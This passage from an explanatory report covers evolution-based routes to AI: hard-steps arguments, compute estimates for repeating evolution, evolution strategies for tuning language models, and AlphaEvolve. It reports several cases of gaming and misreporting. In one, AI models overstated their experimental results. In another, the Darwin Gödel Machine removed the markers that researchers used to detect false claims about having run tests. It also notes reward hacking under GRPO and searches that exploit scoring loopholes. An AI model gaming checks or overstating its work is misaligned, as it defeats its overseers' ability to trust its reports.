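The timing of our evolution is also evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose it takes n steps in a row, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is 0.8⁷, or 21%, which would be unremarkable. With a hundred, it would be about 2 in 10 billion.

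The economist Robin Hanson used this model to argue that there were probably only a few hard steps. The model also suggests that at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model can't be used to work out how hard each step was, and a single step could be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence probably is rare, because if it usually evolved quickly, it would be odd that it took most of the Earth's habitable period to evolve here.

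Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't "cripple" it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their work as an example of why even popular arguments about feasibility need careful checking. The argument matters less than it did in 2012, because AI systems can now do much of the mental work it was meant to show is possible. It still matters to anyone who wants to build AI by repeating evolution, because a search that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would be useless.

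### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution, assuming that the Earth wasn't unusually lucky. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimate counts the work done by all animal brains since the first neurons:

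| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Animals alive at any time | 10²¹ |
| Operations per second in each nervous system | 10⁴ |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ |
| Total operations | 10⁴¹ |

The typical animal in this estimate is a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that their nervous systems together perform about as many operations as all human brains. The estimate covers roughly 600 million years.

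Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. The largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, which suggests a few times 10²⁷ for 2026. Repeating evolution would take tens of trillions of times as many operations. Even if runs kept growing fivefold every year, reaching that scale would take about 20 years, and developers can't increase their spending that quickly for long.

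Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate, that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The low end seems to be a mistake. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons, and their simplest model of a neuron takes about one operation per second. Speeding this up a billionfold requires 10³⁴ operations per second, not 10³¹. Over a year that comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to Cotra's total.

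Engineers wouldn't have to copy everything evolution did. Much of natural selection went into things like fighting parasites, and it repeatedly weeded out the same fatal mutations. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but had no way to tell which. A reduction of 5 would leave 10³⁶ operations. A reduction of 10 would leave 10³¹, still thousands of times more than the largest runs, while a reduction of 25 would leave few enough for a laptop.

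The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the animals' surroundings. According to a calculation in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a simulation could use 4 × 10²⁴ operations per simulated second on the environment without changing the total much. That is about 4,000 operations per simulated second for each worm, which is enough for a simple game but not for realistic soil. No one knows whether simple games would be enough to evolve general intelligence.

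Cotra treated the evolution figure as close to an upper limit, giving only about a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computation with the methods of 2020. Her other estimates were much lower. One was based on the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The largest training runs now use thousands of times more than that, but only a tiny fraction of the evolution figure. They have produced systems that can prove new theorems and do a day's worth of programming. But those systems learned from text written by people, so they also relied indirectly on the evolution of human brains.

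### Flight without breeding birds

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that engineers will create AI by understanding and building learning algorithms, much as the Wright brothers developed their airplane. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, studied how wings produce lift, and built and tested their designs. They didn't search over thousands of generations of random body plans.

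He also argues that automated search works best for things that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. For example, a program that recognises trucks in photographs has to cover an enormous variety of shapes and colours, but a computer can test it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms are the opposite. Gradient descent fits into a few lines, but testing a new learning algorithm properly can occupy a large computer for weeks. If each test took a week, a million tests on one machine would take 19,000 years.

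For this reason, Byrnes expects automated search to adjust only a few settings. He adds that if it designed the whole learning method, the result might run very slowly, because programmers can't easily speed up a program they don't understand.

The Wrights' work on flight combined understanding with trial and error. In 1901, they tested about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel they had built, and kept the shapes that worked best. They used their understanding of flight to decide which shapes to try, but still relied on cheap tests to choose among them. A researcher can similarly test a learning rule on a small network before trying it on a large one.

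### Learning rules found by machine

An evolutionary search has produced a well-known learning algorithm since 2021, when Byrnes could still say that people had invented all of them. The algorithm, Lion, is a rule for adjusting a network's weights that Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023. The search started from a rule that people had designed, made random changes to its code, and tested the results on small networks. The researchers then simplified the best result by hand. Lion also worked well on much larger networks, so testing on small networks can address part of Byrnes's objection about how much computation such a search needs.

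A stronger example came from Google DeepMind in 2025. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had many AI players learn a large set of games. A second network took the place of a learning rule written by a person. It took each player's actions, predictions and rewards as input and determined how the player should change. The researchers trained this network so that players following its rule earned more reward.

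The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on 57 Atari video games, and also did well on games the researchers hadn't used to develop it. Finding it took about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as much as three ordinary training runs. Experts who spend weeks designing a rule can easily use more than that.

This is good evidence against Byrnes's claim that people will have to invent the learning rules, but weaker evidence for evolutionary search. Oh and colleagues improved the second network by gradient descent, which gave them a slope for each of its weights instead of just a score for the whole rule. They also designed the framework the rule worked in, including what information it received and what it could change.

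AI systems might also invent learning methods by reasoning about them, as human researchers do. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

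Human researchers were still well ahead on that task. Even if AI catches up, Byrnes could be wrong only about who does the work. An AI that studies a problem, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an experiment is doing engineering rather than blind search, so he could still be right about the process.

### Trying random changes

Evolution strategies are the simplest way to improve a neural network by selection. In each generation, the program makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and combines the changes, counting those from higher-scoring copies more heavily.

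This method can find the slopes that gradient descent uses, without calculus. The network from the beginning of this report has one connection of strength 1, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. If we lower the strength to 0.9, the output is 1.8 and the squared error is 17.64. If we raise it to 1.1, the output is 2.2 and the squared error is 14.44. The error falls by 3.2 as the strength rises by 0.2, so it falls at a rate of 16, the same slope we found with calculus. With a billion weights, the program changes all of them at once in each copy, so it needs many copies to separate the useful changes from the useless ones.

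Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that evolution strategies could compete with ordinary reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots. Their main trick was a way to use many processors at once with little communication between them. Normally, processors that train a network together have to exchange gradients, which are long lists of numbers. But if each processor has the random seeds that the others use, it can reproduce their changes to the network, so each has to send only its score, a single number.

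Evolution strategies saved a lot of time without saving much computation. With 1,440 processors, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. On Atari games, they needed 3 to 10 times as much play as A3C, a standard method of the time, to reach the same level, but each step took only about a third of the computation. One hour of training on many processors used about as much computation as a day of A3C, and gave better results on 23 games and worse on 28.

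Salimans and colleagues also explained why evolution strategies should have an advantage when many actions come before the final score. Ordinary reinforcement learning explores by adding randomness to each action, so the more actions there are, the harder it is to tell which of them mattered. Evolution strategies add randomness only once, to the weights, before the game starts, so a longer game doesn't make the estimate of how to change the weights noisier.

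### Tuning language models without gradients

A language model solving a mathematics problem is in a similar position, because it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested whether evolution strategies could improve such models, which have billions of weights. Most researchers had assumed that was far too many for the method. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies of the model per generation, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with only a few million weights.

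Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, on a number puzzle. For example, a model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by five of the seven models, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
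|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies beat the other methods on all seven models, even though the researchers tuned the other methods' settings for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reward, and the smallest model, for example, almost never solved a puzzle at first. Changing the weights directly can produce a slightly different model that does solve some.

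In another test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers. Asked to name a primary colour, for example, it should have answered just "Red". Under GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This didn't happen with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this method favours good models whose close variants are also good, while the close variants of a model that cheats are often bad.

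These results come from narrow tasks and fairly small models. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also tuned Qwen models in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* and found that evolution strategies only roughly matched GRPO. In both studies, the models had already learned language and arithmetic through gradient descent in pretraining. Such fine-tuning may depend on only a few directions, as explained in the section on mathematics, which would help explain why so few copies were enough.

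### A million copies on one processor

Sarkar and colleagues developed a faster evolution strategy called EGGROLL. A language model stores its weights in large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An ordinary evolution strategy draws a random change for each of them. EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in total, and multiplies the row and column numbers to get the change at each position. Each copy's change has a simple pattern, but the sum of many such changes can have any pattern.

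This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Tuning a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors raised its score on the American mathematics exam AIME 2024 from 13% to 30%, and on the following year's exam from 7% to 33%. Each exam has 30 questions, so correct answers rose from roughly 4 to 9 on the first and from 2 to 10 on the second. On a harder competition, the score rose only from 11% to 13%. GRPO needed more memory than the researchers had, so they couldn't compare the two methods.

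They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. Its weights were whole numbers from a small range, which saves computation but makes ordinary gradient descent difficult, because the output changes in jumps. With a population of 1,048,576, the model's error was 3.40 bits per byte (roughly one character) of text. A similar-sized conventional network, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text, reached 3.58.

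The evolved model did slightly better than the conventional one but used about 180 times as much processor time. The two networks also had different designs, and the conventional one was trained with a basic form of gradient descent. Both results are poor by the standards of large models, since English contains only about 1 bit per character. The experiment shows that selection can train a language model from scratch and that extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of text, but it doesn't suggest that large models should be trained this way.

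Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out how noisy the method is. For a table with m rows and n columns, one random change gives an estimate of the slopes whose average squared error is

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)

times the squared length of the true list of slopes. For 4,096 rows and columns, the first two terms come to about 16.8 million and the last to about 16,000. EGGROLL's shortcut therefore adds only 0.1% to the noise. Nearly all of it comes from having so many weights, which is a problem for any evolution strategy.

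The shortcut can also bias the result. Kaya and Hashemi proved that the average update is exact when the score is a quadratic curve, like the squared error in the example with one connection. They also constructed a more complicated score for which the updates push the weights away from the best solution. Smaller random changes reduce this bias.

They also test each random change only once, whereas EGGROLL tests it in both directions, as in the example with strengths of 1.1 and 0.9. Their version compares each change's score with the average score of the others, so it can try twice as many changes with the same amount of computation. On models with up to 14 billion weights, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal training time, and significantly worse in none. With a model of 8 billion weights, it scored 14.1 percentage points higher on a set of school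 mathematics problems. These tests don't show an advantage over gradient descent, because they only compare one evolution strategy with another.

Evolution strategies are most attractive when gradients aren't available. For example, *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to artificial neurons that either fire or stay silent, as biological neurons do. A tiny change in a connection usually has no effect on such a neuron and occasionally makes it fire, so there is no useful gradient.

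### AlphaEvolve

Programs are even harder to improve by gradient descent than spiking networks. Nobody can change a line of code by a millionth, and a random change to the text usually breaks the program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, gets round this by having a language model write the changes. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores it.
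2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version that did well and shows it to a language model, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. The language model suggests changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in a database and returns to step 2.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. A method that the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It made part of the software for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution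 in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve copies programs, the copies inherit most of the original code, and the better ones produce more copies, so it passes the test for evolution that the brain theories struggled to pass. Unlike mutation, though, its variation isn't blind. The language model that changes the programs was trained on a vast amount of code and takes the program it is changing as input. If a program has a slow loop, the model is more likely to suggest a faster one. AlphaEvolve therefore combines selection much like nature's with variation closer to human thinking.

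The evolutionary search and the language model both contribute to AlphaEvolve's success. It did worse when the researchers made it start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier improvements, and also when they used only a small language model.

Better guesses also reduce the amount of selection needed. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system from 2023, typically needed millions of suggestions from a weaker language model, while AlphaEvolve could work with thousands. Later in 2025, Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which found a new best solution to a problem about packing circles into a square after only 150 suggestions. The problems differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is still large.

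In AlphaEvolve, the language model's weights stay fixed during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describes a method that keeps training the model on the problem, so that successful attempts change how it makes later ones. Selection supplies the examples and the model learns from them by gradient descent, so the search depends even less on chance. The method improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

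### When selection is worth the cost

Google's job scheduling suited AlphaEvolve because a simulator could score a new program quickly, many machines could test different versions at the same time, and there was no gradient to follow. Drug development also lacks a gradient, but a clinical trial takes years, so nobody could run one for each of a million random molecules. Selection is of little use for training a large language model from scratch, because a gradient is available and each full test is extremely expensive.

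Fine-tuning lies in between. A program can check the answer to a number puzzle instantly, but it can't calculate how each weight affected whether the answer was right. Reinforcement learning estimates these effects from randomly sampled answers. The estimates are noisy, so evolution strategies can compete. Evolution strategies also use less memory, because they only run the model and don't store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

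Parallel machines help most when time matters more than total cost, as with the humanoid that learned to walk in 10 minutes. Adding machines does little if each test depends on the result of the one before.

The score also has to be reliable, because selection rewards whatever raises it. In November 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported that when they used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, they had to write the scoring programs carefully to keep the search from exploiting rounding errors and other loopholes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 project, was an AI system that repeatedly rewrote its own code. When the researchers tried to use it to reduce false claims about having run tests, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims.

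A larger search makes this worse. If the scoring program gives one candidate in 100,000 a falsely high score, a search through a million will find about ten. Evolution strategies have some protection because they average over the whole population, so a single freak result barely changes the weights. A system like AlphaEvolve keeps the individual program with the best score, so one undetected loophole can be enough to make it select the wrong program.
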